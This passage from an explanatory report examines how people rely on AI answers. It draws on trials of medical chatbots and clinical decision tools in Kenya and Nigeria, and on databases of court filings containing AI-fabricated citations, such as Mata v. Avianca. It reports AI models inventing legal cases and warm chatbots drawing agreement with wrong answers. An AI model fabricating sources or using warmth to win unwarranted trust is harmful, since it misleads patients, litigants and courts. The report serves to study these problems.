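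Longer answers can undo some of this work. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The clinicians who ranked answers on MOOVE also tended to prefer longer ones, so training on such rankings could make users trust answers more without good reason.

More detailed displays of uncertainty do not necessarily help either. In a large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that showing uncertainty for individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more often but did not help them detect errors. Showing it for relations within the answer made people click fewer links and search the web less, seemingly because they treated the display as a substitute for checking. A single uncertainty rating for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers.

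Explaining why an AI is uncertain may add little. In an experiment with about 200 people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that such explanations changed neither people's confidence in their decisions nor how much they said they relied on the AI. Average confidence was 5.78 out of 7 both with an explanation of the uncertainty and with no explanation. People were more confident when the AI was more certain, so they noticed the level of certainty.

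*The Decision to Verify* (2026) gave people fact-checking tools and found that some checked every answer while others never saw a need to. Participants were also more likely to agree with a wrong answer from a warm chatbot than from a neutral one. Training a model to be friendlier may therefore undo some of the benefit of training it to be more careful.

### Members of the public with medical questions

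Participants in these experiments mostly judged finished answers, but people with a health problem have to describe it themselves and then decide what to do. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to use one of three chat models or any other source they liked. Participants read medical scenarios, named possible conditions, and chose a course of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

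When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose correctly in fewer than 44.2 per cent, no better than the control group. Participants often left out important details, and some did not adopt the models' correct suggestions.

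The trial provides little evidence about fabrication, because most of the gap arose in the exchange between user and model. A model that never invented anything would still give poor advice to someone who forgot to mention a stiff neck. The researchers also did not compare a cautious model with a confident one, and their participants were not actually ill. The results do suggest that a model should ask for missing details, but ranking single answers does little to teach this.

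### AI advice in clinics

Clinicians may be better than the public at using AI advice. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, a tool used at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. While a clinician writes up a visit, GPT-4o reviews the notes and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician can ignore a yellow signal but must acknowledge a red one before going on, and can still reject the advice.

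Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians access to AI Consult. The study covered 39,849 visits, and physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from a sample of 5,666. Clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

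A later trial at Penda's clinics, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, made patients' health its main measure. Its researchers included three of the Penda staff behind the first study. The trial randomized 103 clinicians and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) whose clinicians had the tool and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the result was compatible with anything from a 45 per cent reduction to an 8 per cent increase. Experts rated the notes written with AI as better.

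*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how notes could improve more than care does. At two clinics in Nigeria, 21 health workers wrote a plan for each patient and then revised it after reading feedback from a language model. They changed their prescriptions for 54 per cent of patients. Academic physicians who read the notes preferred the revised plans. But physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests gave mixed results.

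Rankers in ethics tuning, like the academic physicians, judge a text without examining the patient, so they may reward a plan that looks thorough but does not suit the case. Even expert rankers who know the drug and the disease can miss this.

People in the clinic studies also filtered advice poorly. The health workers in Nigeria followed about a third of the model's recommendations, but they picked the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's only slightly more often than chance. In Kenya, Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 of the AI outputs behind red alerts. The experts considered 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered 716 of these decisions unjustified.

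None of the three studies measured fabrication separately. An unsafe alert could contain an invented fact or a poor judgement about a real one. Penda used a general version of GPT-4o with detailed instructions and did not train it further, so the results don't show whether ethics tuning would have made the tool safer. The 14-day trial found no serious harm caused by the tool, but a trial of that size could easily miss a fatal error that occurs once in 20,000 visits.

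### Whether people ignore constant caveats

A common objection to ethics tuning is that people will stop noticing warnings they see all the time. Penda's experience supports this. In early tests, the tool gave too many red alerts about missing details in patients' histories, and Korom and colleagues report that clinicians may start to ignore alerts when the threshold is too low. At the start of the study, 35 to 40 per cent of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. The system's slow responses contributed to this.

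Penda made the tool faster, adjusted the threshold, coached its clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40 per cent in the control group. The reduction in treatment errors was 4 per cent in the first month, which could be chance, and 13 per cent afterwards. People can therefore keep responding to warnings if the warnings are selective and someone encourages them to respond, but a patient using a chatbot at home gets no such coaching.

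Limiting caveats to the answers that need them is also difficult. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a model that is wrong 25 per cent of the time and has well-calibrated confidence. To cut its error rate to 5 per cent by withholding doubtful answers, a developer would have to withhold more than half of its right answers.

Suppose the developer adds a caveat to those answers instead. Of 100 answers, 75 are right and 25 are wrong. At most about 37 right answers and 2 wrong ones would appear without a caveat, so at least 38 right answers and 23 wrong ones would have one. About three in five caveats would be false alarms. Users would notice, because people's acceptance of AI answers depends more on the accuracy they observe than on stated confidence, according to research cited in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*.

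The objection therefore applies strongly to adding the same caveat to every answer, and less strongly to hedging based on confidence alone. Penda's system suggests a partial reply, since its red alerts depended on both the likelihood and severity of harm. A chat model could likewise mention small doubts about a film date briefly or not at all, and save prominent warnings for errors like a daily dose of methotrexate. Researchers would still have to test whether people keep noticing those warnings over months of use, since the hedging experiment by Kim and colleagues lasted about 20 minutes.

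### Reports from clinicians and courts

Surveys and case reports show that fabrications reach people outside experiments. In a 2025 study of medical hallucination, Kim, Jeong and colleagues surveyed 70 clinicians, and 91.8 per cent said they had encountered it. Some of the 70 may not have answered the question, since 91.8 per cent of 70 is not a whole number. The survey does not measure what share of answers contained a fabrication, because a clinician who had seen one in a thousand answers would count the same as one who saw them daily. Clinicians who had noticed a serious error may also have been more willing to take part.

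Courts provide better-documented cases. In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, lawyers cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of such cases. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, along with a few in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. The total has grown quickly:

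| Date | Decisions in the database |
|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | 712 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

The December figure comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), the May figure from Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, and the November figure from Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

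Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). The pattern is similar in a separate British collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), which provisionally attributes 64 of 100 entries to people representing themselves and 18 to lawyers. Lee warns that these figures do not show which group makes errors more often, and that some entries are only suspected or disputed. Still, people without a lawyer are the users least able to check a citation.

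The number of new cases may be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth as of late November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and thinks the total is small, "all things considered".

Some of the decline may disappear as he finds more cases. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the 2,334 decisions from before 2026. The database held only 712 at the end of December 2025, so it seems to have gained about 230 older decisions since then. The latest quarters are probably incomplete in the same way. Courts also take time to rule, so a decision in September may concern a document filed in spring.

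### What reported incidents leave out

A fabricated citation enters the database only if someone looks it up, a court mentions it, and Charlotin hears of the decision. If the opposing party does not check the citation, or the case settles first, the citation goes unrecorded. Coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. Invented court cases are unusually easy to confirm, so they are probably overrepresented among known incidents compared with errors such as misleading summaries of real decisions. In medicine, a patient who takes a wrong dose may never tell anyone that the advice came from a chatbot.

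Nobody knows how many legal documents people prepare with AI. If that number doubled while the number of detected fabrications stayed the same, the rate of detected fabrications would have halved. Chat records would only partly solve this problem because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, they show what users write next but mostly not what they believe or later decide.

Connecting a change in incidents to training is even harder. Some entries in Charlotin's database do not identify the AI tool, and developers seldom disclose in detail how they trained a particular version of a model. A fall in invented citations could come from ethics tuning, but also from models that search the web, software that checks references, or lawyers who have read about the fines. As with tests of released models, researchers could separate these causes only by comparing versions that are identical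 except for the penalty. Here they would also have to track what users do with the answers.
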